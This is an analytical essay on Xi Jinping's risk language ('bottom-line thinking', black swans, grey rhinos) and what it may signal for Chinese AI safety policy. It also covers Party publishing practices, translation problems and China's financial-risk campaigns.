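# Bottom-line thinking and worst-case language in Xi Jinping's approach to AI risk

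## How Xi's words on risk reach the public

Xi Jinping is general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, president of China and chairman of the Central Military Commission. He often uses a few set phrases to warn officials about danger. "Bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) means preparing for the worst while working for the best result. "Extreme-scenario thinking" (极限思维), a stronger term, means planning for extreme conditions. A "black swan" is a rare, high-impact event that nobody foresaw, and a "grey rhino" is a large, visible danger that people neglect. In 2026 Xi also spoke of preventing "loss of control" (失控) of artificial intelligence.

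Chinese leaders have applied bottom-line and worst-case language to shaky banks and epidemics. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025, during the tariff war with the United States, the Party leadership called for bottom-line thinking and contingency plans for the economy. On 20 July 2026, the front page of China Information News carried both a feature about storms in Zhejiang and a summary of a speech by Xi on AI. The feature, *坚持人民至上 筑牢底线思维* (2026), credits Xi, who ran the province two decades ago, with bringing bottom-line and extreme-scenario thinking to disaster work there. Before Typhoon Bavi landed on 11 July, Zhejiang moved more than 2.68 million people, closed 12,154 schools, kindergartens and similar institutions, and halted work on 830 building sites. In doing so, officials held the "safety bottom line" (安全底线). In the speech, Xi called for a firm 安全底线 for AI too.

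Xi's words on risk had a clear practical meaning in the typhoon. A village Party secretary twice visited an 81-year-old woman who did not want to leave her house, and eventually helped her down the hill to a shelter. It is much harder to say what the phrases mean for AI, and what an outsider can learn from them, if anything. That depends partly on the kind of document in which they appear.

### The Party bodies and their publications

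The Political Bureau, or Politburo, is the committee at the top of the Party. It had 24 members in April 2025 and meets in private. From time to time it holds a "collective study session", at which an outside academic or a government expert lectures on a topic, the members discuss it and Xi gives a speech. The choice of topic can show what the leadership thinks is important, according to the introduction to *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), a translation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

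Two Politburo study sessions have been specifically about AI, one in 2018 and one in April 2025. The computer scientist Gao Wen led the first, a year after China issued its national AI plan. According to ChinaTalk (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology, that session was presumably meant to clarify how officials should interpret and carry out the plan. A session on 30 January 2026 covered "future industries", including quantum technology, nuclear fusion and robots with AI. According to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026), technology takes up about a quarter of the current Politburo's study sessions, up from about 15% between 2018 and 2023. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of specialists' comments, that experts inform the leaders through these sessions and Xi signals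 his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy.

Xi also chairs the Central National Security Commission, the Party body that coordinates security policy. The commission's office and the Party's propaganda department wrote a 150-page manual on Xi's security doctrine, which Party committees across China received in early 2022. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security* introduces one chapter of the manual to English readers.

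Most of what these bodies release appears in Xinhua, the state news agency, or *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. Xinhua issues the official summaries of closed meetings, and *Qiushi* prints speeches and doctrinal essays. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) calls *Qiushi* a flagship magazine of the Central Committee, the larger body from which Politburo members are chosen.

### Summaries, full texts and public speeches

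China-watchers call the official summary of a closed meeting a readout. It is short and comes out within a day or so, and officials weigh every phrase in it. Specialists therefore judge emphasis by how much space a topic gets and which words are new. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, noted that the April 2025 readout had a whole paragraph on AI safety, when readouts usually have only a sentence or two on it. This is fair evidence that the topic had gained importance.

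A topic's absence from a readout is much weaker evidence. Helen Toner of Georgetown University remarked that the same document mentioned neither large language models nor artificial general intelligence, but she left open whether the leaders were not thinking about them or did not want to feature them for an outside audience. Some omissions are deliberate. According to Asia Society's *Politburo signals stability, Xi’s dual calls, reserve-currency push*, readouts of Politburo meetings sometimes end with a reference to "other matters", a phrase that can conceal politically sensitive business.

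Xinhua's readout of the January 2026 session left out much of what Xi said about risk. Its only mention of danger was a short phrase telling officials to "guard against related risks". *Qiushi* published the speech itself on 1 June. In that text, which the newsletter Sinocism translated as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), Xi concedes that China has plenty of weak spots and warns local governments against chasing trends and recklessly "burning money". Neither point was in the readout. The speech also specifies the "related risks". In the Chinese text, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026), Xi names loss of control of technology (技术失控), breaches of ethical norms and the abuse of data, and he calls for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with them. An analyst working from the readout in February would have had no reason to think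 that Xi had raised loss of control.

A delay of this length is not unusual. Xi delivered *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (2026) to provincial and ministerial leaders on 20 January, and it appeared in *Qiushi* on 30 April, a hundred days later.

A full text in *Qiushi* is the best evidence of what Xi wants officials to hear, because officials have to study it. On 12 June 2026, eleven days after the January speech appeared, the Party committee of Jishou University, a provincial university, took it up as the first item on its agenda. *党委会第一议题学习资料* (2026), the packet that the university's propaganda department prepared for the meeting, opens with Xinhua's summary of the article. Still, the official text may differ from what Xi said in the room. Outsiders cannot check whether he used the words "loss of control" on 30 January or whether an editor added them during the spring. The June text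 does show that by then the leadership was willing to have every Party committee in the country read them.

Neither "bottom-line thinking" nor "extreme-scenario thinking" appears in the January speech. Both appear in the readout of the Politburo's next study session, on natural disasters, where Xi told officials to firmly establish these ways of thinking, according to CSIS's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十五次集体学习时强调*. So the phrases do not appear every time Xi discusses a subject that involves risk. Two sessions are too few to tell whether their absence in January meant anything.

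When Xi speaks in public, abroad or to foreign guests, the wording is certain, but summaries can leave out what he said about risk. The government released the full text of his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that same day, in Chinese and English. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, observes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that his richest earlier speeches on AI came from study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), an official account of the Shanghai speech reproduced by the Chinese Consulate General in Chicago, leaves out his sentence on forestalling loss of control, as does the Chinese summary that ran beside the typhoon feature.

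Xi's public speech is open to doubt because he was launching a new international organisation for AI and wanted other governments to join. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, argues in the same collection that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show foreigners that they share their worries. She leaves open whether the shift in tone is strategic or opportunistic. What Xi tells foreign governments may be sincere, but it does not instruct Chinese ministries as a study-session speech does. When the same wording appears in both kinds of speech, as "loss of control" did in 2026, there is stronger evidence that it matters to him than either speech provides alone.

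### One word for safety and security

Someone who searches only the official English texts for Xi's favourite phrase, "bottom line", will miss some uses of it. Fortune quoted a call for "bottom-line thinking" from the April 2025 readout, but the official English in Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting on economic situation and work* (2025) has "preparing for worst-case scenarios". The official English of the July 2026 speech translates 安全底线 ("safety bottom line") as "line of security".

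The hardest word to translate is *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers who work on AI generally use "safety" for preventing harm from a system's own faults or behaviour, and "security" for protecting against an adversary, such as a hacker or a hostile state. In July 2026 Xi asked, "当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？" The official translation, in Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, is "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" Sinocism's version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses "safety" instead. With "safety", Xi seems to be worried that an algorithm will make a decision that hurts people. With "security", he could equally be asking who might tamper with the algorithm, or whether its decisions could threaten the state. The Chinese sentence supports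 both readings without requiring the speaker to choose one.

Context sometimes helps clarify which dangers the Party means. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) examines a call for an AI *anquan* oversight system in the decision of the Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting that set economic and social policy in July 2024. The call appears in a passage on public security, alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, concluded that the drafters had in mind large-scale threats to the public, not politically sensitive content, which comes up in a separate section. But the call also comes directly after one to strengthen cybersecurity, and an official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. Sheehan remained unsure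 which dangers the Party meant.

### Development and security

Later in the July speech, Xi describes China's own policy. In the Chinese text, printed in the bilingual edition of his *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), he says that China has always given equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). The official English version omits this balance and has China laying "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". English readers therefore see a promise of caution where Chinese officials see a familiar pair of goals, neither of which may be sacrificed to the other.

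The pair belongs to the Comprehensive National Security Concept (总体国家安全观), the doctrine that Xi announced in 2014. It extends national security beyond military and intelligence matters to the economy, technology, ideology and many other fields, where officials are trained to treat threats as seriously as military ones. Its foundation is political security, above all the security of the Party's rule. Officials are also expected to cultivate a "consciousness of calamity" (忧患意识), the habit of expecting trouble in good times. When addressing other countries, Xi takes a narrower view of security. In Shanghai, he asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

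The doctrine was partly a correction to the Party's decades-long practice of judging local leaders largely by economic growth. The Center for Strategic Translation's editors describe how Xi came to see that growth had brought corruption, disruptive technologies and foreign ideas along with wealth. The 2022 manual compares development and security to the two wheels of a cart. Officials have to pursue them together, because growth pays for stability, which in turn protects growth. The idea was part of the security doctrine from 2014 but entered economic planning documents only in the late 2010s.

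Pairing development with security gives officials a reason to regulate AI, since an accident or an attack could undo what development has gained. It also makes delay look dangerous. Chinese policy advisers like to repeat an old Party saying, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Xi balances the two goals in a single sentence of his January 2026 speech. It begins with the need to coordinate development and security, turns to loss of control, and ends with a good environment for innovation and industry. The sentence includes no rule for cases in which the two goals conflict.

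The manual defends policies as protection against social rupture and national decline, though Xi had earlier justified them on other grounds, such as reducing inequality. The Center's editors could not tell whether these dangers were the real reasons for the policies or arguments added later. They suggest that talk of danger might just be a convenient way to get reluctant officials, or Xi himself, to back expensive reforms.

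Xi's language on AI risk can be read in two ways. It may reflect real reasoning about rare catastrophes, in which the chance of an enormous or irreversible loss changes what the leadership does today. Or it may consist of fixed, approved phrases that officials repeat on cue, whose main use is to mobilize the bureaucracy behind whatever the centre has made its priority.

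## Bottom-line thinking: its origins and its two meanings

Xi has used "bottom-line thinking" to mean both planning for the worst and setting a line that nobody may cross. Which meaning he intends partly determines whether the phrase expresses real reasoning about catastrophe.

Both senses appear in *习近平关于防范风险挑战、应对突发事件论述摘编* (2020), an official volume of Xi's statements on risk. The Party's Institute of Party History and Literature drew its 404 passages from more than 180 speeches, instructions and other documents, and many of the passages had not been published before. Each passage is dated, between November 2012 and July 2020, so the book is useful for tracing when Xi said something. But the editors printed only extracts, so a statement's absence from the book is weak evidence that he never made it.

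### The first uses

Sources disagree about when Xi first used the phrase "bottom-line thinking". Oikawa (2016), in *China's Social Divisions and the Search for a Common "Baseline"*, dates it to his address to the 18th Party Congress in November 2012, when he came to power. According to a list of Xi's popular expressions from People's Daily Online, the website of the Party's main newspaper, he first emphasised bottom-line thinking at "an important meeting in 2013", which the list does not name. The list cites the Party newspaper Study Times, and the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, translated the list into English.

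The evidence for 2013 is better. Hu Jintao, the outgoing leader, gave the main report to the congress. Xi spoke to the new Central Committee on 15 November 2012, and in the extract printed in the 2020 volume he urged officials to think of danger in times of safety but did not use the phrase "bottom-line thinking". He came close on 30 November, when he recommended thinking about the bad side of the economy, preparing as fully as possible and trying for a fairly good result. So he had the idea in 2012, though he may not yet have had the phrase.

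The two dates may also be compatible. "Since the 18th Party Congress" is the Party's usual way of saying "since Xi took over", and Xi said in June 2018 that he had stressed bottom-line thinking many times since that congress. Oikawa's date probably marks the start of the period, with the first prominent use coming some months later.

By the summer of 2013, newspaper writers were already stretching the meaning of "bottom-line thinking". On 9 August, Liu Gen (柳根, 2013), a columnist in the Zhengzhou Daily, applied the phrase to people and places that start with no advantages and have to work their way up. His example was Shenzhen, a city once poor in scientific resources that had become known for innovation. Liu was encouraging his readers, and his use of the phrase involved neither a worst case to plan for nor a line to defend.

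Some accounts place the origin much earlier. In 2021 Hangzhou Normal University gave its Party committee a packet of six articles about how Xi had practised six kinds of thinking when he ran Zhejiang, the last of them bottom-line thinking. Xi had listed the same six kinds, in the same order, for officials in January 2019. The articles are therefore weak evidence that he used the phrase in Zhejiang. They look more like the result of searching his earlier career for examples to fit a later list.

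### Xi's definition

In the People's Daily Online version of his definition, Xi adds that officials should prepare for the worst so that they are ready, do not panic and keep "firmly grasping the initiative". By initiative he means being able to act on one's own plan when trouble comes, instead of reacting to someone else's.

The 2020 volume dates one version to 10 December 2013, when Xi told the Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting that sets economic policy, to apply the idea to everything. He gave this instruction because China was trying to get past the "middle-income trap", where many developing economies stall, and he thought a country at this stage faced more risks, and more complicated ones, than it had when it was poor. He listed excess industrial capacity, local government debt, property, shadow banking (lending outside the regulated banks) and mass protests. Officials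 had to keep local problems in any of these from becoming national ones.

In January 2018 Xi used a wooden barrel to explain what he called the "fundamental meaning" (根本含义) of bottom-line thinking. A barrel with one short stave cannot be filled to the top, but a barrel with a hole in its base holds no water. Officials should guard against every kind of risk, he said, but should concentrate on those that could delay or interrupt the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". This gives them a reason to rank dangers by how much damage they would do to the whole project, though they must still work out which would do the most.

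### Mao, Deng and the sense of peril

Party writers trace bottom-line thinking to Mao Zedong. In May 1945, closing the Party's Seventh Congress, Mao listed seventeen difficulties that might lie ahead. They included civil war, famine and the loss of territory, and the last was any difficulty nobody had thought of. Mao expected to win, but he wanted the Party to base its policy on the worst possibility.

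Kong Cuiping (2022), a doctoral student in philosophy at Nanjing University, explains Mao's reasons for bottom-line thinking in *论毛泽东对底线思维的探索与思考*. Mao believed that the young Party had suffered terrible losses because its leaders hoped for the smoothest possible course and never considered the hardest. They were reckless when things went well, then dug in and eventually fled when things went badly. He concluded that preparing too late did more harm than preparing too early, and that preparation could also prevent the danger, as when readiness for war makes war less likely.

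Kong quotes an instruction from Mao that is very close to Xi's definition. Mao advised thinking about both the good and the bad side of everything, striving for the good outcome and preparing for the bad one. Xi has praised this habit, in words Kong also quotes, as important "political experience and political wisdom" for governing the Party and the country.

Later writers gave the name "bottom-line thinking" to what Mao did. In 2021, study material for the Party's centenary at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics included an article describing it as Mao's "working method". Kong's history is also selective. She writes that Mao stayed alert to danger after the socialist system was in place, but she does not mention the Great Leap Forward, the campaign to speed up industry and farming that he launched in 1958 despite his own advice about the worst case. It led to a famine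 that killed tens of millions of people.

Deng Xiaoping's contribution is harder to find. Zhang Weiwei, a Fudan University professor who often defends Xi's policies, claims that bottom-line thinking passed directly from Mao to Deng to Xi, according to *baseline thinking*, an analysis by the research firm China Policy. In *“一國兩制”實踐中的底綫思維*, Leng Tiexun (2017), a scholar at Macao Polytechnic Institute, quotes what Deng told the people drafting Hong Kong's Basic Law, the city's constitution after its return to China. Deng told them in 1987 that "one country, two systems" was new and would bring many things nobody could foresee, but in the quoted remark he did not say how to prepare for them.

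Behind bottom-line thinking is an idea much older than the Party, the "consciousness of calamity" (忧患意识), which translators also call a "sense of peril". Kong connects it with the ancient belief that hardship and worry keep people alive, and with the ideal of being the first to worry about the world's troubles. In June 2014 Xi described the Communist version as worrying about the Party, the country and the people.

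A sense of peril is an attitude, and bottom-line thinking is supposed to add action, but Xi does not always distinguish the two. In June 2018 he said that he stressed bottom-line thinking to remind the Party of an old warning not to forget danger in times of safety, ruin in times of survival or disorder in times of order. Officials could follow that warning without doing anything beyond worrying. In January, by contrast, Xi had used the metaphor of the barrel to tell them which risks to put first.

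### A line that nobody may cross

The ordinary Chinese word for "bottom line", 底线, means the lowest acceptable condition or limit. It also refers to the boundary line on a football pitch or tennis court. As Leng explains, people draw such lines according to their interests, morals or laws, and do not tolerate anything that crosses them.

This makes the second meaning quite different from the first. Officials have to plan for the worst that might happen when no rule can prevent it, as with a typhoon. But the Party can forbid acts that officials are able to refuse, such as taking a bribe, and punish anyone who disobeys.

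The Party used the second meaning in its discipline rules of October 2015. According to Oikawa, "bottom line" appears repeatedly in the new code of conduct and the accompanying list of punishments, where it means the basic ethical standards that members must always meet. The campaign to publicise the rules used the slogan "Maintain high standards, preserve the *di xian*" (bottom line).

Oikawa sees this as a marked change. In her view, Xi's bottom line was earlier a foundation to build on, and the anti-corruption drive made it a watchword for discipline. But Xi seems to have added a new use while keeping the old one. As early as December 2013, he spoke of keeping growth from falling below a "bottom line" in the same passage where he told officials to prepare for the bad. China Policy also mentions "seven baselines" for online behaviour from 2013. Xi still used the term in its planning sense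 in speeches in 2016 and 2017.

When applied to Hong Kong, "bottom line" mainly means a prohibition. In 2017, on the twentieth anniversary of the city's return to China, Xi said that three things would touch the bottom line and that he would never allow them: endangering national sovereignty and security, challenging the power of the central government or the authority of the Basic Law, and using Hong Kong to infiltrate or undermine the mainland.

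Leng's main example of bottom-line thinking in practice is a dispute over oaths in Hong Kong's legislature. In October 2016 two newly elected legislators, Leung Chung-hang and Yau Wai-ching, used their swearing-in to promote independence and insult China. On 7 November the standing committee of China's national legislature issued an interpretation of the Basic Law under which anyone who refuses to take the oath properly loses the right to office. Hong Kong's High Court then declared the two seats vacant. In July 2017 it ruled against four more legislators, including one who had read the oath very slowly and another who had said "People's Republic of China" as if it were a question.

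In this story, Beijing is telling people what it will not accept and punishing those who do it. No one is estimating a probability or preparing for a disaster. Leng says the central government steps in when someone's words or actions conflict with its policy, and then makes clear where the line is. He maintains that all the lines were already in the Basic Law, but a Hong Kong politician might not have known where they were until Beijing explained them.

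Even the full phrase "bottom-line thinking" can have this meaning. In December 2019, after months of protest in Hong Kong, Xi met members of the police and other disciplined services in neighbouring Macao. He told them to establish bottom-line thinking, stay highly vigilant and strike at anything that endangered national sovereignty or challenged the authority of the centre.

### A bottom line for the state

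Liberal scholars in China used the same word for limits on the government. In *Seeking a Common Baseline* (2013), the historian Qin Hui argued that the left and the right could at least agree on basic freedoms, rights and social guarantees. A year later, the political scientist Yu Keping edited a collection in which eighteen scholars discussed a "national baseline", by which they meant the rule of law. They also wanted more democratic decision-making inside the Party.

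Oikawa, who describes both books, points out that the scholars and the Party used the word in the same basic sense, as a minimum standard. They disagreed about who had to meet it. Qin and Yu's contributors wanted a minimum that the state owed its citizens. The Party's discipline rules bind its members, and Xi's lines in Hong Kong bind residents and politicians there.

Some intellectuals were willing to accept much less. In February 2014 Zi Zhongyun, a former director of the Institute of American Studies at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told a meeting of liberal editors and writers that the government and the people still seemed to agree on one thing, that neither wanted turmoil. Her remarks circulated again on social media about two years later. By then, Oikawa writes, the government had banned terms such as "universal values" and "constitutional government" from the media and the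 classroom, and reform-minded scholars found it increasingly hard to discuss the rights they had in mind.

### When both meanings apply

Xi combined the two meanings in a speech on the economy on 14 December 2016. He said officials should fully estimate the worst possibility and make sure through their work that it did not happen. They had to hold the bottom line, he said, in finance, people's livelihoods and the environment.

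Finance is the hardest of these cases. In October 2015, after violent swings in the stock market, Xi called for new regulation to hold "the bottom line of no systemic risk". Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at some institutions will spread through the whole financial system. The phrase sounds like a prohibition, although nobody decides to have a financial crisis as an official decides to take a bribe. A crisis can develop when many banks, companies and local governments each borrow a little too much, without any of them crossing an obvious line.

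In December 2016 Xi pointed out that the American subprime mortgage crisis had broken out overnight, and said that if China ever had a big problem, it would very likely be in finance. The following July he named high debt as the main source of financial risk. China's total debt had reached 247% of GDP by the end of 2016, up 104 percentage points from 2008. Xi had already made reducing debt a priority, and he now called for finding and dealing with dangers early, because it would be too late once something had gone wrong.

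He also prohibited running a financial business without a licence and told the authorities to go after Ponzi schemes, corrupt insiders and people who manipulated markets. This is a sensible way to combine the two meanings, because a government trying to prevent a crisis can ban some of the behaviour that leads to one.

The two meanings, planning for the worst and prohibiting it, differ on what to do if the line is crossed. Someone planning for the worst needs a response ready, and Xi gave one in December 2014, when he said that a threat of systemic risk would call for decisive, "surgical" treatment. On 29 October 2015, three days after he called for a bottom line of no systemic risk, he said that China should try to avoid major risks or, if they came, be able to withstand them. The prohibition doesn't allow for that second possibility. In July 2017 Xi told officials not to overlook a single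 risk or let a single hidden danger pass. A local official held to that standard may be better off hiding a bank's weakness than admitting that it could fail.

China Policy says that officials who depart from the Party's baseline take a serious political risk, because their superiors may regard this as disloyal. Its example is from the early days of COVID-19, when raising the alarm about a new virus in Wuhan served the public but crossed the Party's line.

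A rule that something must never happen also sets no limit on the money or effort spent preventing it. Xi has rejected this way of thinking at least once. In April 2016 he told a meeting on cybersecurity that there was no such thing as absolute security, and that pursuing it at any cost would put a heavy burden on the country and might leave other things unprotected. This is good advice for planners, but an official whose superiors have told him that something must never happen will find it much harder to follow.

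### What the English versions lose

"Bottom-line thinking" is the most literal translation, and it at least keeps the original's reference to a line. But in English "the bottom line" usually means a company's profit or the main point of an argument, so a reader new to the phrase might think Xi wants his officials to worry more about money.

The official translation, "preparing for worst-case scenarios", conveys the planning much more clearly but loses the prohibition. XISU's *百个双语词汇98底线思维* (2021), an entry in a bilingual glossary from Xi'an International Studies University, does the same. The Chinese entry ends by saying that the success of reform depends on controlling risks and holding the bottom line (守住底线), which the English translates as "risk management and contingency planning". The English also omits the Chinese entry's odd claim that a person who thinks this way works out the worst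 that could happen and then accepts it, though Xi certainly did not want the Macao police to accept the worst.

China Policy and Oikawa prefer "baseline". The word works well for minimum standards, such as the rights that Qin Hui had in mind. But in English a baseline is often just a starting point for measuring change, and it doesn't suggest danger. The official English version of Xi's July 2026 speech on AI uses "line of security", which conveys a limit but not the need to prepare for the worst.

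## Black swans and grey rhinos in Party risk campaigns

Bottom-line thinking requires officials to prepare for the worst but doesn't specify where the worst might come from. Since 2017 the Party has also warned them about "black swans" and "grey rhinos," terms it borrowed from popular American books.

### Taleb's swan and Wucker's rhino

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, popularized the term "black swan" in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. Europeans believed that all swans were white until they reached Australia and saw black ones. Taleb defines a black swan as an event that has enormous effects and that nothing in past experience convincingly pointed to. Afterwards, people explain it as if they could have predicted it.

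Whether an event is a black swan depends on what the observer knows. In Taleb's example, a butcher kills a turkey, which surprises the turkey but not the butcher. The turkey's keeper has fed it every day, and each meal has made it more confident that the keeper is kind, so it feels safest just before it is killed.

Since nobody can forecast black swans, Taleb advises people to make themselves hard to ruin by avoiding heavy debt and keeping spare cash and capacity, which help against many kinds of shock.

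Michele Wucker, an American policy analyst, thought people were too quick to blame disasters on black swans. In *The Gray Rhino* (2016), she describes large, probable and visible dangers that the people in charge neglect anyway. They tend to deny the problem, then put off a decision, and often panic before they act. Wucker wants them to act early, while the danger is easier to deal with.

A government worried about black swans should therefore hold reserves and limit its debts, whatever it expects to happen. If it sees a grey rhino, it should deal with that particular danger, even if it has reserves.

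The Diplomat (2019) explains Xi's use of "black swan" with the term's looser meaning in finance, an unlikely and unexpected event. People can still list and plan for an unlikely event, as engineers do with the worst flood in a hundred years, but they can't list a black swan in Taleb's sense, because nobody has thought of it beforehand.

### How the animals became official language

The Chinese translation of Wucker's book came out in 2017, during a drive against financial risk. In mid-July the leadership held the National Financial Work Conference, usually a five-yearly meeting. The 2020 volume of Xi's statements includes passages on finance from his speech there, and they mention neither black swans nor grey rhinos. But on 17 July People's Daily told readers in a front-page commentary to guard against both. The ChiNext, an index of smaller companies' shares, fell by about 5% that day.

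Ten days later Wang Zhijun, an official in the Party's central economic office, said the rhinos he had in mind were shadow banking, the property bubble, the debts of state-owned companies, local government debt and illegal fundraising. His list fits Wucker's definition well, because the leadership had known about most of these problems for years. Xi had warned about shadow banking, property and local debt in December 2013. In December 2016 he listed eight financial risks that were building up, including those three and internet finance.

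In a speech on 5 January 2018, Xi told officials to be highly vigilant about black swans and also to guard against grey rhinos. His audience, according to Huanqiu, the website of the Party-owned Global Times, was the newly chosen members of the Central Committee and the leaders of provinces and ministries. By then he was talking about much more than finance. In February 2020 he recalled that he had listed sixteen specific risks in eight areas in that speech, including a major epidemic like SARS, the respiratory disease that broke out in southern China in 2002.

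In April 2018 Xi said that officials could set off "black swan" and "grey rhino" events if they badly handled the closure of outdated industry along the Yangtze river. He was describing a single problem that everyone could see, so "grey rhino" alone would have been enough. He seems to have added "black swan" because the two terms were by then used as a pair.

### The speech of 21 January 2019

A year later Xi devoted a seminar at the Central Party School to bottom-line thinking and major risks. Hundreds of senior officials attended, and about a dozen provinces moved the annual meetings of their people's congresses so that their leaders could be there, according to the South China Morning Post's *Be vigilant about threats to China’s stability and reforms*. All seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, were present.

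The leadership had reasons to be nervous. China was in a trade war with the United States. Its economy had grown by 6.6% in 2018, the slowest rate in 28 years, and imports had fallen by 10% between November and December, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Chinese President Xi Cautions Heightened Vigilance in Party Speech*.

The readout, Xinhua's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, lists seven fields of risk: politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and Party building. Xi repeated his sentence about black swans and grey rhinos almost word for word, then went through the fields in turn.

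Political security came first, followed by control of the internet and the education of young people as "successors" of socialism. For the economy, Xi wanted officials to protect jobs, make it easier for small companies to borrow and close "zombie" enterprises, which survive only on credit. They also had to protect Chinese projects and staff abroad and keep fighting corruption.

Xi's remarks on social stability covered people who had lost money in financial crimes with many victims. Officials were to recover the assets and give the victims "educational guidance". So Xi was worried about what the victims might do as well as about their losses.

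The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Jinping Warns Against the “Black Swans” and “Gray Rhinos” of a Possible Color Revolution* interprets the speech as a warning about an uprising against the Party. Some of the evidence supports this. Xi put political security first, and in 2015 he had said that hostile forces were trying to start a "colour revolution" in China. But he also spoke at length about loans, housing and employment, which matter to the Party even if nobody is trying to overthrow it.

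Jamestown also reports that over the New Year holiday, political circles in Beijing were asking who or what the black swans and grey rhinos were. Wang had named five grey rhinos in 2017, but Xinhua's summary does not show Xi specifying which of the many dangers he raised are rhinos and which are swans.

Xi called preventing major risks a "political responsibility" of every Party committee, government and leading official. They had to foresee how events would develop and what dangers might be hidden in them. He asked for four mechanisms: to study risks, assess the risks of decisions, coordinate the response and assign responsibility. Each level of government was to supervise the level below. The risk assessments could change what officials decide, if officials use them before approving a project. Xinhua's summary gives no deadline and no standard for judging whether an official has done enough.

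CSIS's *How the CCP Governs* includes a document from a township, the lowest level of government, that invokes Xi's speech and copies his sentence about black swans and grey rhinos. Repeating approved wording is a normal part of Party campaigns, so the document is weak evidence that the township did anything new, and its leaders could inspect a dam or a fireworks shop without using the phrase.

### AI in the 2019 speech

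Xi did mention AI in the section on science and technology, where he put it first among the fields that needed new laws. His words were "围绕人工智能……等领域，加快推进相关立法工作" ("in fields such as artificial intelligence, speed up the relevant legislation"). The other fields were gene editing, medical diagnostics, autonomous driving, drones and service robots. Gene editing was an obvious choice because the scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of gene-edited twins two months earlier.

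The same sentence also calls for a monitoring and early-warning system, but for the security of science and technology in general, not specifically for AI. CSIS's English translation runs the parts together, so a reader could easily think that the warning system was meant to focus on AI as well. In the Chinese, the list of fields that includes AI applies to the legislation. Xi had asked for an early-warning mechanism for AI at the Politburo study session three months before, so by January 2019 he had called for both AI legislation and early warning for AI, though in different speeches.

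Most of the passage is about China's weakness in innovation. Xi complained about duplicated resources and scattered research teams, and he wanted faster progress on national laboratories. Beijing Review's *Safeguarding National Security* (2020), a collection of extracts for foreign readers, quotes him as saying that China needed to improve its "systems and capacity" in this area. Security here mainly means being able to develop technology without depending on others. Xi mentioned AI as one of several new technologies that the law had not caught up with, but he did not connect it to black swans or grey rhinos. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned about a "grey rhino" in AI six years later.

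### The drive against shadow banking

Finance is a good test of whether naming a grey rhino makes officials act sooner, because the results can be measured in money.

In much of China's shadow banking, an ordinary bank sold savers a "wealth-management product" that paid more than a deposit, then passed their money through a trust company to a property developer or a local government's investment firm. The loan stayed off the bank's books, so the bank held little or no capital against it. Savers assumed that the bank would repay them if the borrower couldn't. By the broad measure that China's banking regulator published in December 2020, shadow banking peaked at 100.4 trillion yuan at the start of 2017, more than China's annual GDP.

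In July 2017 Xi warned that the clean-up would bring market swings and bad press. He told officials to "scrape the poison off the bone" and not be swayed by market sentiment or public opinion. Later that month he made preventing major risks one of three "tough battles" on the way to the Party's 2020 goals, alongside reducing poverty and pollution.

In February 2018 regulators took over Anbang, an insurer that had bought foreign companies and hotels with money from short-term savings products. New rules in April required financial firms to stop guaranteeing that investors would get their money back. By the end of 2019 shadow banking had shrunk to 84.8 trillion yuan. China once had about 5,000 online platforms that matched savers with borrowers, and by November 2020 regulators had closed all of them. Total debt stopped climbing and stayed at about 250% of GDP in 2017 and 2018.

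The campaign also hurt savers and private companies. When the online platforms closed, they still owed savers more than 800 billion yuan. Private companies that had relied on shadow loans struggled to replace them, and defaults on corporate bonds reached a record in 2018. In his January 2019 speech, Xi told officials to balance growth with the prevention of risk. The following month he told the Politburo that preventing risk should rest on steady growth, a softer line than scraping the bone. Debt then jumped during the pandemic, reaching about 280% of GDP by the end of 2020.

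The drive also contributed to the collapse of the property market. Developers had been among the biggest users of shadow loans. As these loans became harder to get, developers relied more on dollar bonds and on selling flats before building them. By 2020, buyers' deposits and mortgages provided about half of the industry's funds, so some of the risk had moved from investors in trust products to families waiting for their homes.

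In August 2020 the government introduced the "three red lines", which limited a developer's debts relative to its assets, its own capital and its cash. A company that crossed all three could not increase its borrowing. This was a serious attempt to stop the industry from growing on credit, but many developers needed new loans to repay old ones. Evergrande, which owed more than $300 billion, defaulted in December 2021. In 2022 buyers at hundreds of unfinished projects threatened to stop paying their mortgages. Sales of new property fell from 1.79 billion square metres in 2021 to 0.97 billion in 2024.

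The red lines were only one cause. Developers had built and borrowed too much, families had fewer children, and lockdowns kept buyers at home. But the government cut off credit to companies that could not survive without it and had no adequate plan for the flats they had already sold.

Xi's warnings do not seem to have led to early action. Shadow banking kept growing for about three years after he warned about it in 2013. Nearly seven years passed between his warning about property and the red lines, and in 2015 and 2016 the government made it easier to buy homes because so many stood unsold. Wucker would recognise this as putting off the decision.

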